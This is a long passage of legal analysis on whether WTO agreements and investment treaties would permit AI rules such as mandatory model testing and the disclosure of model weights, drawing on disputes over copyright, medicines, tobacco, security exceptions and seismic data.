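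Under the third step, harm to right holders is unreasonable if an exception causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income. The Europeans estimated the loss to all right holders at $53.65 million a year by applying the lowest licence fees to the number of exempt businesses likely to play the radio. The United States based its estimate on what the two largest collecting societies had paid out, and put the loss to European right holders at between about $416,000 and $708,000. The panel found both calculations relevant but adopted neither, and held that the United States had not shown that the business exemption avoided unreasonable harm. The business exemption therefore failed all three steps, while the homestyle exemption passed them all.

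For AI training, this reading of the second step helps authors. A government that lets developers copy books for free cannot defend the law by showing that authors were selling few training licences when the law was passed. Authors would still need evidence of a market, because the panel considered only current and near-future conditions. The first step is harder to apply to training. The panel measured the exemption by the share it covered of the businesses that Berne's negotiators had meant to charge. A training exception might benefit only a few dozen companies but cover almost every work on the internet. Both sides could quote the panel, which said that a "case" could be described by its beneficiaries, the types of work or other factors.

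The United States has never made the business exemption comply with the ruling. Arbitrators valued the Europeans' loss at $1.1 million a year, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*. Their award, the WTO's *United States* (2001), left out indirect or potential harm to other rights, although the panel had counted potential harm when deciding whether there was a breach. The Europeans asked for permission to retaliate in January 2002, but the arbitrators suspended that proceeding a month later at both sides' request. In 2003 the United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for music copyright holders, under an arrangement that expired in December 2004.

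Since then, the main visible result has been a series of addenda to a US status report. The United States filed the 244th in April 2026 (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026) and had reached the 247th by July (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). A large economy can evidently keep a copyright exception that breaches TRIPS for decades at little cost. A breach over AI training might cost more, since the amount would depend on the licence fees foreign authors had lost.

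### Copying a medicine for the regulator, 2000

Canada allowed makers of generic medicines to make and use a patented medicine to obtain marketing approval while the patent was still in force. In the patent's last six months, they could also manufacture and stockpile the medicine for sale after the patent expired. The Europeans challenged both rules, and Canada defended them under Article 30 of TRIPS, a version of the three-step test for patents. The panel accepted the marketing-approval rule but rejected the stockpiling rule, as UNCTAD's *Canada-Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products* (2020) summarises. Canada abolished stockpiling in the same year as the ruling.

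In the WTO's *Canada* (2000), the panel treated the two rules differently because of how much each took from the patent owner. The stockpiling rule set no limit on quantity, so for six months owners could not stop rivals from making as much of the product as they liked. The panel considered copying for approval limited because companies could make only what the approval process required and could not sell it. The Europeans argued that owners should also get the extra years without competition that would result if rivals could start seeking approval only after the patent expired. The panel held that this extra time was not part of a patent's normal exploitation because it came from the rules on medicines, not the patent.

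This supports Norland's safety laboratory, which would also copy only for approval. The comparison is imperfect because Article 30, unlike the copyright test, forbids only an unreasonable conflict with normal exploitation and takes account of the legitimate interests of third parties.

Canada also argued that the United States had wanted the same exception for itself during the TRIPS negotiations. The Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Canada* notes that the panel declined to consider this because nobody had documented that part of the negotiations. A government that defends an AI audit by citing what the 1994 negotiators intended should expect to be asked for records too. The panel also found no breach of Article 27.1, which bars patent law from discriminating between fields of technology, because the Europeans had not shown that Canada's exceptions applied only to medicines. A patent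 exception written only for AI would be easier to challenge on this ground.

### Banned works in China, 2009

China's copyright law used to deny protection to works whose publication or distribution was illegal. The United States complained in 2007 that this broke China's duty to give foreign authors the rights that the Berne Convention guarantees. In its defense, China relied on Article 17 of the convention, which preserves governments' power to control the circulation of works.

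In *China* (2009), a WTO panel accepted that China could ban a work but held that it could not deny the work copyright on that ground. Even if censors keep a film out of every cinema, its owner must still be able to sue someone who sells pirated copies, because copyright protects a private right and censorship serves a public interest. In 2010, China deleted the sentence in its law that denied copyright to banned works.

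Norland therefore could not punish the developer of a banned model by letting anyone copy the model's source code. The weights may not have this protection, since TRIPS probably does not require states to give them copyright.

The United States had cared more about its claim that China set the threshold for prosecuting counterfeiters and pirates too high, so that sellers of pirated goods could escape prosecution by keeping their stock small. The panel upheld two of the three American claims at least in part, but found too little evidence for this one, according to the American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards*. A government that accuses another of protecting AI developers' secrets too weakly would likewise need evidence about the market as well as a legal argument.

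### Tobacco brands in Australia, 2018 and 2020

Since December 2012, Australia has required tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in drab brown packets, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logos. Cuba, Honduras, the Dominican Republic and Indonesia complained to the WTO that this destroyed the value of trademarks. A panel ruled for Australia in 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020. Tobacco companies also challenged plain packaging through investor claims under other treaties.

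The complainants had to identify which trademark right Australia had violated. Article 16.1 of TRIPS gives an owner the right to stop others from using confusingly similar signs, but the Appellate Body held that it does not give the owner a right to use the trademark. Australia had left the companies free to sue anyone who copied their logos, so it had not interfered with the right in Article 16.1.

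Article 20 separately protects trademark owners by forbidding states to encumber the use of a trademark "unjustifiably" by special requirements. The panel weighed how heavily plain packaging restricted the companies against the reasons for it. It found those reasons strong enough, given the harm from smoking and the evidence that plain packaging helped to reduce it. The Appellate Body agreed, and added that a panel need not always consider whether a milder measure would have worked.

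Copyright and trade secret protection in TRIPS are also rights to stop others from doing things. If Norland bars a model from sale or requires a warning on it, the developer can still stop others from copying its code or stealing its weights. Neither rule takes away an intellectual property right, and TRIPS has no equivalent of Article 20 for copyright or trade secrets that would require Norland to justify these rules.

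The Australian case is less useful for defending compulsory publication. A developer that has to publish its weights can still use them but can no longer keep them from its rivals, so the requirement damages the kind of right that TRIPS protects. Whether it breaches TRIPS depends on whether Article 39 restrains the state at all.

### Court orders with effects abroad, 2025

A phone maker cannot build a 5G phone without using inventions that other companies have patented. Owners of these standard-essential patents often disagree with phone makers about the licence fee, and the two sides sue each other in several countries at once. From 2020, Chinese courts issued anti-suit injunctions, which ordered some patent owners not to start or continue cases abroad and threatened them with daily fines if they disobeyed. In 2022, the EU complained to the WTO that China was keeping European companies out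 of European courts.

The first ruling, in February 2025, only partly favored the EU. According to EU Reporter's *EU appeals panel report in WTO dispute with China on anti-suit injunctions* (2025), the panel accepted that China had a policy, which began with guidelines from the Supreme People's Court, and held that China had to be more open about its court judgments. But it did not accept the EU's interpretation of TRIPS, and the EU appealed. Arbitrators heard the case in place of the Appellate Body because both sides had joined the interim appeal arrangement.

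The arbitrators' award of 21 July 2025, the WTO's *China* (2025), largely reversed the panel. It rests on Article 1.1 of TRIPS, which requires members to "give effect" to the agreement. The arbitrators held that a member must do this "without frustrating the functioning of the systems of protection and enforcement" that other members run in their own territories, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China*. Article 28.1 gives a patent owner the right to stop others from using the invention, so a Chinese order that kept the owner from enforcing a German patent in Germany frustrated the German system.

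*WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, criticises the award as a sharp departure from established readings of Article 1.1. The objection has some force, because the article does not mention other members' systems and expressly lets each member choose how to implement TRIPS. Without some duty toward those systems, however, a member could respect every patent at home and still make foreign ones useless.

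Nobody yet knows how far the duty extends. Wolters Kluwer expects that the duty may stop German, British and American courts from issuing similar orders. *The WTO TRIPS Agreement and Conflict-of-Laws Rules in Intellectual Property Cases* raises the possibility of much wider effects on cross-border cases, including copyright cases. The EU pursued the matter further in March 2026, when it asked for a panel on China's worldwide licensing terms for standard-essential patents (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026*, 2026).

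Most AI rules with effects abroad seem permissible under the award. Suppose Norland made developers pay for training done in another country. Authors would gain additional income and could still sue in that country. Norland would come much closer to the Chinese policy if it paid authors only if they dropped their lawsuits elsewhere, or if its courts ordered them to drop those lawsuits.

Compulsory publication is again the difficult case. If Norland made a developer publish its weights, they would no longer be secret anywhere, so no other WTO member could protect them as undisclosed information. The developer's government could argue that Norland had frustrated every other member's system of trade secret protection. Norland would reply that the award concerned court orders that stopped patent owners from suing, and that Article 39 covers only dishonest commercial practices. A confidential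 audit would avoid the problem because the weights would stay secret.

### What a ruling is worth now

The EU obtained a final decision against China through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its original members include Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and the EU. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025, but India and the United States have not joined. In July 2026 the EU called on other WTO members to join.

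A dispute over an AI law can therefore still end in a binding ruling if both governments participate in the arrangement. Japan could take a complaint about the EU's AI Act to a final ruling, for example, and Canada could do the same with a complaint against China. Governments outside the arrangement can agree to arbitrate a single appeal, as Turkey did with the EU in 2022 in a case about medicines, but a state that expects to lose has little reason to agree.

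The absence of the United States matters most, because many of the largest AI developers are American. Its cases can still stall on appeal, and that is unlikely to change soon. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 98th time on 23 June 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). The EU said in July that conditions were still not right for resuming talks on reform.

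### Complaints about lawful measures

WTO law also allows a government to complain about a measure that breaks no rule. In a non-violation complaint, the government argues that the measure has taken away a benefit it could reasonably expect from an agreement. For instance, if one country lowers its tariff on a product and then subsidises its own producers, foreign exporters may gain nothing from the lower tariff even though the subsidy is legal. A situation complaint, which is rarer, can rest on any other circumstance with the same effect.

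Article 64.2 of TRIPS barred non-violation and situation complaints for the agreement's first five years, from 1995 to 1999, while members discussed how such complaints should work. Members never agreed, and kept extending the moratorium. They failed to extend it again at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, and it lapsed on 30 March, according to a WTO news item reposted in SUFE's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*. Gervais notes in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* that most commentators paid more attention to the collapse of a separate moratorium, on customs duties for digital transmissions.

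Members disagree about whether they can now bring these complaints. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that they cannot, because Article 64.3 requires the TRIPS Council to examine the scope and procedure of such complaints and ministers to approve the result by consensus, which has not happened. The opposing view is that the moratorium was the only obstacle, so the ordinary WTO rules on complaints apply once it ends. This view fits the text more easily, because Article 64.2 suspends the complaints for a fixed period and does not make their return depend on agreement on procedure.

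Participants told Third World Network that in April the United States and the WTO secretariat said the subject could no longer be on the TRIPS Council's agenda. Many members preferred to negotiate a solution in the General Council, perhaps in a package with the moratorium on digital duties. No panel has ruled on the question. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) doubted that a large number of complaints would follow.

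If such complaints are available, a developer's government would not need the broad reading of Article 39. It could concede that Norland's law broke no rule, and argue that compulsory disclosure had destroyed the trade secret protection it bargained for in 1994. It would have to show that nobody could reasonably have foreseen such a law. That would be difficult, because drug regulators were already demanding secret test data in 1994 and Article 39.3 expressly provides for such demands. Even if the complaint succeeded, the WTO's dispute rules would not oblige Norland to withdraw the law. The two governments would have to find a mutually satisfactory adjustment, which could include compensation.

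## General trade rules and their exceptions, 2005 to 2026

An AI law can break the WTO's rules on trade in goods or services even if it complies with all copyright and trade secret protections. Norland's testing duty is the most at risk of breaking these rules, because it keeps foreign models off the market until a state laboratory has examined them. The applicable rules depend on whether a model is a good or a service.

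### Goods, services or neither

The WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers requirements and testing for goods only. None of the three mentions AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026) notes that AI affects goods, services and data flows.

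A hospital scanner with a model inside it is clearly a good. A chatbot that people in Norland use through a website, while the weights stay on a server in California, is clearly a service supplied across a border. A file of weights that a customer downloads and runs at home is harder to classify. Customs officers would treat a disk containing the file as a good, but a download has no physical form, and WTO members have never agreed how to classify it. They had less need to agree before their moratorium on customs duties for digital transmissions ended. One could also argue that the customer has bought a licence to use intellectual property rather than a good or a service, in which case only TRIPS would apply. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, finds the EU's AI Act difficult to evaluate under the WTO agreements because their rules do not suit the technology.

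Classification as a good or a service matters because the GATT's main duties, such as national treatment for imports, apply to all goods. Under the GATS, a member promises market access and national treatment only for the service sectors it lists in its schedule. If Norland never listed computer services, it may have made neither promise for chatbots.

Old schedules of trade commitments can cover more than their drafters expected. The United States listed "other recreational services" in the 1990s and later insisted that it had not meant gambling, but the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that gambling was included. WTO panels have also developed a principle of technological neutrality (Lachmann 2025, *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*), under which a commitment on a service generally extends to new ways of delivering it. A 1994 commitment on data processing might therefore cover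 a language model.

### Mandatory tests and certificates

The TBT Agreement applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules that lay down characteristics for an identifiable group of products, and to the procedures for checking that products comply. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory, with the ethics guidelines that most other initiatives produced. It is less clear whether the Act lays down product characteristics, because it sorts AI systems by risk. In a case Malaysia brought over EU biofuel rules, a panel treated being "renewable" as a characteristic of a fuel. Being low-risk could similarly be a characteristic of an AI system.

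Article 2.2 of the TBT agreement forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security. Article 5.1.2 forbids tests that are stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that a product meets its requirements. For example, Norland could not repeat its full examination each time a developer fixed a small bug if a shorter check would give it enough confidence.

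Companies often have to reveal secrets to get a product approved, and the TBT agreement allows for this. Article 5.2.3 limits the information a state may demand to what it needs to assess the product and set its fees. Article 5.2.4 requires the state to keep information about foreign products as confidential as information about domestic ones, and to protect legitimate commercial interests. Norland would therefore have to explain why its laboratory needs the weights and could not assess the model from its answers to queries. The secrecy rule in Norland's law helps it meet the confidentiality duty, though a laboratory with poor computer security might still breach it.

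States must also base their regulations and tests on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the aim. If a technical regulation follows such a standard and pursues one of the aims the agreement names, panels presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This presumption does not cover testing procedures. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was working on 47 more. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. It gives no method for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so Norland could fairly call it ineffective for that purpose.

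### The AI Act before the TBT committee

WTO members must notify each other of draft regulations and tests that may significantly affect trade and do not follow an international standard. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, naming consumer protection, health and safety among its aims. The notification covered both stand-alone AI systems and those inside physical products, but it doesn't prove that stand-alone AI counts as a good, because members can notify measures they aren't obliged to. According to Lachmann, China once told a WTO committee that it had notified a regulation only "to show good will".

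In March 2022, China raised a formal eight-point concern about the draft. It said the definition of AI systems was too broad and asked the EU to remove market surveillance authorities' power to see source code. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also said that an authority would have to give reasons for requesting the code, and would need it to assess high-risk systems. China later questioned the assessment procedures and whether the penalties were proportionate.

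Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its draft but adopted little from China's comments, and that the definition in the final Act is still broad. But the EU did not argue that AI fell outside the TBT agreement, whereas South Korea had once made that argument about a wireless internet standard. States seem to have stopped making objections of that kind.

A concern has no legal force. By late November 2025, members had raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times without persuading China to change them. But all 11 disputes that led to findings under the TBT agreement had also been raised in the committee as concerns, so Norland should take a concern seriously. The committee has also begun to discuss AI apart from any particular law. In November 2025 it held a session on standards for critical and emerging technologies, including AI, one of eight thematic sessions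 that year according to Business and Maritime West Africa.

### Online betting and the necessity test, 2005

The GATT and the GATS both have general exceptions for measures that would otherwise breach them. The leading ruling on the GATS exceptions followed a 2003 complaint by Antigua and Barbuda that American federal laws prevented its online gambling companies from taking bets from Americans. The Appellate Body held that banning remote gambling was equivalent to setting a quota of zero, and therefore breached the American promise of market access. In *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, Soprana (2024) considers whether the AI Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, also conflict with WTO rules.

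The United States relied on Article XIV(a) of the GATS, which excuses measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. According to the WTO report, the United States argued that remote gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud, addiction and betting by children. The Appellate Body accepted that these concerns fell within the exception, and then asked whether the bans were necessary.

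To decide this, a panel weighs the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps to protect it, and how much the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with any less restrictive alternative that is "reasonably available". The alternative must give the state its chosen level of protection and be practicable, without prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

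The defending state must first make a case that its measure is necessary, but it doesn't have to rule out every possible alternative. The complaining state must propose an alternative, and the defending state must then show why it would be inadequate. The original panel had faulted the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because a law can't be compared with negotiations whose result is unknown. Norland would therefore not have to consult the governments of foreign developers before calling its law necessary.

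The American laws passed the necessity test but failed under the opening words of Article XIV, which forbid a state from applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries or disguises a restriction on trade. Antigua named four American firms that took remote bets and had apparently escaped conviction. The Appellate Body thought a few cases proved little without evidence of the wider pattern of enforcement. But the Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American firms take remote bets on horse races, and the WTO found that the United States had not shown that its bans on such betting applied equally to foreign and domestic firms. Arbitrators later allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property obligations towards the United States worth $21 million a year. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*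 still lists the dispute as pending.

### Could Norland justify its testing duty?

A government that challenged the testing duty under the GATS would first have to show a breach. Norland admits any model whose developer complies with the law, so the duty looks more like a quality condition than a quota of zero. The duty also applies to both domestic and foreign developers, but identical rules can still breach national treatment if they disadvantage foreign suppliers in practice, for example if the laboratory tested domestic models in a week and left foreign ones waiting for months.

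If a panel found a breach, Norland could rely on the exception for public order or on Article XIV(b), which covers the protection of human life and health. A footnote limits the public order exception to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. Article XIV(b) has no such footnote, and it suits a law meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons.

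Few interests are more important than that, but Norland would also need evidence that its tests find dangerous abilities. In the gambling case, the panel rejected the American argument about organised crime for lack of concrete evidence. Norland could cite Casper and colleagues, who argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. The effect on trade would depend largely on how long the tests took.

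The other government would then propose milder alternatives. Norland could reject testing through an API if it showed that queries miss abilities that examining the weights would reveal. It would find it harder to reject a proposal that its staff examine the weights at the developer's offices, where they would have the same access and no copy would leave the building. Norland might answer that the developer could watch the tests and prepare its next model to pass them, or that its staff could not run long experiments on the developer's computers. Without a convincing answer, Norland could probably keep the test but would have to stop demanding that developers hand over the weights.

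Norland would have trouble satisfying the opening words of Article XIV if another of its laws exempted a local developer, as the horse racing law seemed to exempt American betting firms. This would be true even if officials applied the testing law itself fairly.

The GATS exceptions excuse only breaches of the GATS, so they would not help Norland if the handover also breached TRIPS. The TBT agreement has no list of general exceptions, because Article 2.2 already allows for legitimate objectives. Under that article, the complaining state must prove that a regulation restricts trade more than necessary. Norland might therefore prefer a panel to treat the model as a good. Many trade agreements with a source code clause incorporate the GATS general exceptions, so the necessity test also applies to some disputes over code.

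### War and other emergencies, 2019 to 2022

Article XXI of the GATT, Article XIV *bis* of the GATS and Article 73 of TRIPS contain separate exceptions for national security. The three are almost identical, and *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them all. A state may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

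The United States has long maintained that each state judges for itself whether the exception in Article XXI applies. A WTO panel first ruled on this question in *Russia* (2019). Ukraine had complained in 2016 that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia's only defence was Article XXI, and it argued that the panel had no power to review its use of the article.

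The panel held that the words "which it considers" let a state judge whether an action is necessary, but not whether one of the listed circumstances exists, because otherwise the list would not limit anything. The panel also quoted the American delegate at the 1947 negotiations, who had warned that a broad exception for security interests "would permit anything under the sun".

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. The state must also say which security interests are at stake, with more detail required the less the situation resembles war, and its action must be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the definition, but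 the United States called the panel's report "seriously flawed".

The second ruling concerned intellectual property. Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017, and a pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, then showed programmes belonging to the Qatari sports company beIN. Qatar complained that Saudi measures against expressing sympathy for Qatar kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, and that Saudi Arabia refused to prosecute the pirates. In 2020 a panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Article 73 of TRIPS excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers. The panel did not excuse the failure to prosecute, which had no plausible connection with Saudi security and harmed right holders from other countries too. By the same reasoning, a state in a grave crisis might keep a hostile country's AI developer out of its courts, but it would struggle to justify letting local companies sell stolen copies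 of that developer's source code.

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, arguing that cheap imports and a worldwide surplus of metal threatened industries it needed for its defence. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post, described the definition of an emergency as a low standard that the tariffs might meet. But in December 2022, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, panels held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its gravity for international relations, and that the metal surplus was not. The United States appealed, leaving the rulings without binding force.

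### Would catastrophic AI risk qualify?

Norland's testing law would probably not fit any of the listed circumstances. Testing whether a model helps people enrich uranium has some connection with nuclear materials, but the law covers models in general. Most of these models are not military supplies either, since developers offer them to the public, though a model sold to an army could be.

Norland's remaining option is to claim an emergency in international relations. The 2019 panel required the emergency to exist when the state acts, while Norland wants to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Even a real disaster might not qualify. If a model shut down Norland's hospitals by accident, that would be an emergency, but not necessarily one in its relations with other states. A cyberattack by a hostile government's AI agents during a border crisis would be much more likely to qualify, and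 Norland could then ban that country's models.

A permanent testing law is therefore easier to defend under the general exceptions, which require no emergency. If the TBT agreement applies, Norland can also cite national security as a legitimate objective in peacetime. According to Lachmann, India tried to keep some of its rules out of the TBT committee by saying they served national security, and the United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security among its legitimate objectives.

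The security exceptions would be more useful to Norland after a test. Each has another paragraph that lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and it applies without a war or an emergency. If the laboratory found that a model could explain how to make a nerve agent, Norland could refuse to give other governments the details, even if a WTO agreement would normally require it to share them.

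## Investor claims over regulation and disclosed information, 2010 to 2026

A foreign AI developer that took Norland to arbitration under an investment treaty would have to show that it had an investment there and that Norland had broken a promise about how it would treat investors. No tribunal had ruled on an AI law by late 2026, so the best guides are cases about cigarettes, medicines, phone networks and, above all, seabed surveys.

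### Are model weights an investment?

Most treaties define an investment by listing examples. The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda, for instance, covers any asset with features such as committed capital, expected profit or risk. Its examples include companies, shares, contracts, licences and intellectual property rights. Source code would normally qualify through copyright. A model's weights would have to qualify as trade secrets or under a catch-all term such as "intangible property". Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, think broad definitions could cover source code, software and data, but no tribunal has tested this. They are least sure about users' data, because many countries do not treat data as property.

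Norland's approval of a model might count as a licence. American treaties usually treat a licence as an investment only if it creates rights that domestic law protects. A developer that has never obtained approval has no licence.

Location may be a bigger obstacle, because the investment must be in the host state's territory. Apotex, a Canadian drug company, did preparatory work in Canada to sell medicines in the United States, and a tribunal held that this was cross-border trade rather than an American investment. A developer that serves customers in Norland from California, without an office or data centre in Norland, could lose for the same reason. Other tribunals have required less presence in the host state. In a case against the Philippines, a small liaison office was enough, even though the company provided most of its services from abroad.

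A developer with a subsidiary in Norland clearly has an investment there. But if the parent company in California owns the weights, Norland could argue that the treaty protects only the subsidiary's business, which may be worth a tiny fraction of what the weights are worth.

### What the developer would have to prove

Indirect expropriation requires a loss of substantially all the investment's value. If Norland's testing rules cut a subsidiary's value from $100 million to $90 million, the loss would be far too small. A permanent ban on the subsidiary's only product might be enough. Under many treaties, tribunals must also consider what the investor could reasonably expect and what kind of measure the state took.

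Almost 95% of investment treaties promise fair and equitable treatment, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. States typically breach this standard by acting arbitrarily, denying a fair procedure or going back on assurances that an investor relied on. A developer could invoke a minister's written promise that it would never have to hand over its weights, but it could not reasonably expect Norland to leave AI unregulated forever. Some treaties, including the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, promise only the minimum treatment that customary international law requires, which makes claims harder to win.

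Some newer treaties also ban forced technology transfer. Article 1106(1)(f) of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), for example, barred a state from requiring an investor to transfer technology or other "proprietary knowledge" to a person in its territory. Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that a state might breach such a ban by making a foreign developer give the authorities access to its model before approval. The usual treaty wording only partly supports this argument, because it defines a person as an individual or an enterprise, and a ministry is neither. Norland would take a greater risk if its laboratory were a government company, since an enterprise can be state-owned, or if it sent the weights to a private contractor.

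### Clauses that protect regulation

Tribunals generally accept that a state owes nothing to investors who lose money because of regulation adopted in good faith, for a public purpose and without discrimination. Many newer treaties include this principle. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, for example, provides that non-discriminatory rules protecting public welfare, including safety, are not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, lets governments exclude tobacco controls from investor arbitration but has no such provision for AI.

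Many treaties also provide that their expropriation articles do not apply when a state revokes, limits or creates an intellectual property right consistently with TRIPS. NAFTA had a similar clause that referred to its own intellectual property chapter. Under a clause that refers to TRIPS, an investment tribunal might have to decide what Article 39 means, which no WTO panel has settled. If the tribunal chose the narrow reading, Norland could argue that even compulsory publication of weights was a lawful limit on a trade secret. The developer could still claim unfair treatment, because the clause covers only expropriation.

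American treaties since 2004 usually have another clause that exempts some compulsory disclosure from the ban on technology transfer. The disclosure must "fall within the scope of, and [be] consistent with" Article 39. A confidential handover to a laboratory should be consistent with Article 39 on either reading. But the narrow reading might make the clause useless to Norland, because if Article 39 covers only dishonest commercial conduct and data on drugs or farm chemicals, a developer could argue that a demand for model weights falls outside its scope.

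### Cigarette packets and patents, 2010 to 2017

Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet, up from 50%, and allowed only one version of each brand, so a company could no longer sell both a "red" and a "gold" variety. Philip Morris claimed in 2010 that these rules expropriated its trademarks, and eventually asked for about $22 million. In 2016 the tribunal rejected the claim, finding that the local business had kept most of its value and that Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect health. It ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. One arbitrator dissented in part, considering the limit on brand versions unfair.

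Philip Morris's claim against Australia over plain tobacco packaging failed before the tribunal considered the packaging law itself, which the WTO later upheld. Australia announced its plan for the law in April 2010. In February 2011 Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and that subsidiary brought the claim. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed it as an abuse of rights, because the company had restructured mainly to sue over a dispute it could already foresee. Australia had spent about A$24 million on the case and recovered half.

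Eli Lilly, an American drug company, sued Canada under NAFTA after Canadian courts invalidated its patents on two medicines, Strattera and Zyprexa. The courts had found that when the company applied for the patents, it could not show that the medicines would be as useful as it promised. Eli Lilly asked for C$500 million and argued that requiring this proof was a dramatic change in the law. The tribunal disagreed in 2017, finding that the case law had developed gradually, and ordered the company to pay most of Canada's costs. It left open whether court decisions could breach NAFTA's investment rules even if the courts had given the investor a fair hearing.

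Together, these three awards make it hard for investors to win compensation for a public health rule or a gradual change in intellectual property law. None involved a state that had made a company's secrets public.

### Seismic data off the Canadian coast

Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI) used sound waves to survey the rock beneath the seabed off Canada's Atlantic coast. It licensed the data to oil and gas companies, which used them to decide where to drill. Canadian law required GSI to submit the data to regulators, who kept them confidential for some years and then let others see and copy them. Oil companies could therefore wait and get the data from the regulators instead of licensing them from GSI.

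GSI sued in Alberta. In 2016 a judge accepted that copyright protected the data, but held that the disclosure rules allowed the regulators to release them once the confidentiality period ended. An appeal court agreed in 2017, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the case.

The dispute then moved to arbitration under NAFTA. Lachmann (2023) explains in *Einarsson v Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* that the claimants are a father and two sons with US citizenship, and their company. In their written case, *Theodore D. Einarsson and others v Canada ICSID Case No. UNCT/20/6* (2022), the claimants argue that the Alberta decisions destroyed GSI's business by confiscating its copyright. They also argue that the decisions breached the ban on forced technology transfer by enforcing a requirement to transfer proprietary knowledge to third parties.

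Canada denies any breach. Its *Counter-Memorial on Jurisdiction, Merits and Damages* (2023) argues, among other things, that other countries have similar disclosure rules and that GSI took part in the system voluntarily. The parties also disagree about whether the claim was filed in time. NAFTA gave investors three years to bring a claim after they learned of a breach and of their loss, and the regulators had been releasing data for much longer than that. The claimants answer that the breach became complete only with the Alberta decisions. They filed their claim on 18 April 2019, just within three years of the first of those decisions.

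The tribunal heard the case in Calgary from 3 to 13 March 2025. The Government of Canada's official page on the case, *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson*, lists the claim as US$534.4 million and still showed the case as active in May 2026. No award appears to have become public since then.

The case is the closest precedent for an AI law that forces developers to disclose information, because it separates giving information to a regulator from releasing it to third parties. UNCTAD's *Einarsson v. Canada* summarises the claimants' complaint as concerning disclosure to third parties without compensation. A law that only gave a regulator confidential access would not involve such disclosure. But if Norland's laboratory tested a developer's weights and released them after five years, Norland's law would closely resemble Canada's.

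An AI developer could find it harder than GSI to prove its loss, because GSI sold the data itself, while a developer normally sells a model's answers, not the list of works it trained on. The ban on technology transfer also fits the Canadian facts better than a handover to a ministry, because oil companies are enterprises and a ministry is not. But GSI submitted its data under rules that provided for later release. A developer that trained and launched its model before Norland passed its law could argue that it had no such warning.

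The tribunal could dismiss the claim as too late without deciding whether disclosure is expropriation. Even a decision on the merits would not bind other tribunals.

### Claims by technology companies, 2019 to 2026

In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred operators in its 5G auction from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, on national security grounds, and required them to remove their existing equipment from both companies by 2025. Huawei began arbitration in January 2022, alleging discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. UNCTAD's *Sweden* puts the claim at 5.2 billion kronor, or about $569 million. A procedural order from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, set a May 2025 deadline for the last written arguments after the hearing. Lightfoot and colleagues still listed the case as pending in 2026. An award could show how far a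 government may rely on suspicion of what a supplier might do, which would matter to any country that banned Chinese AI models.

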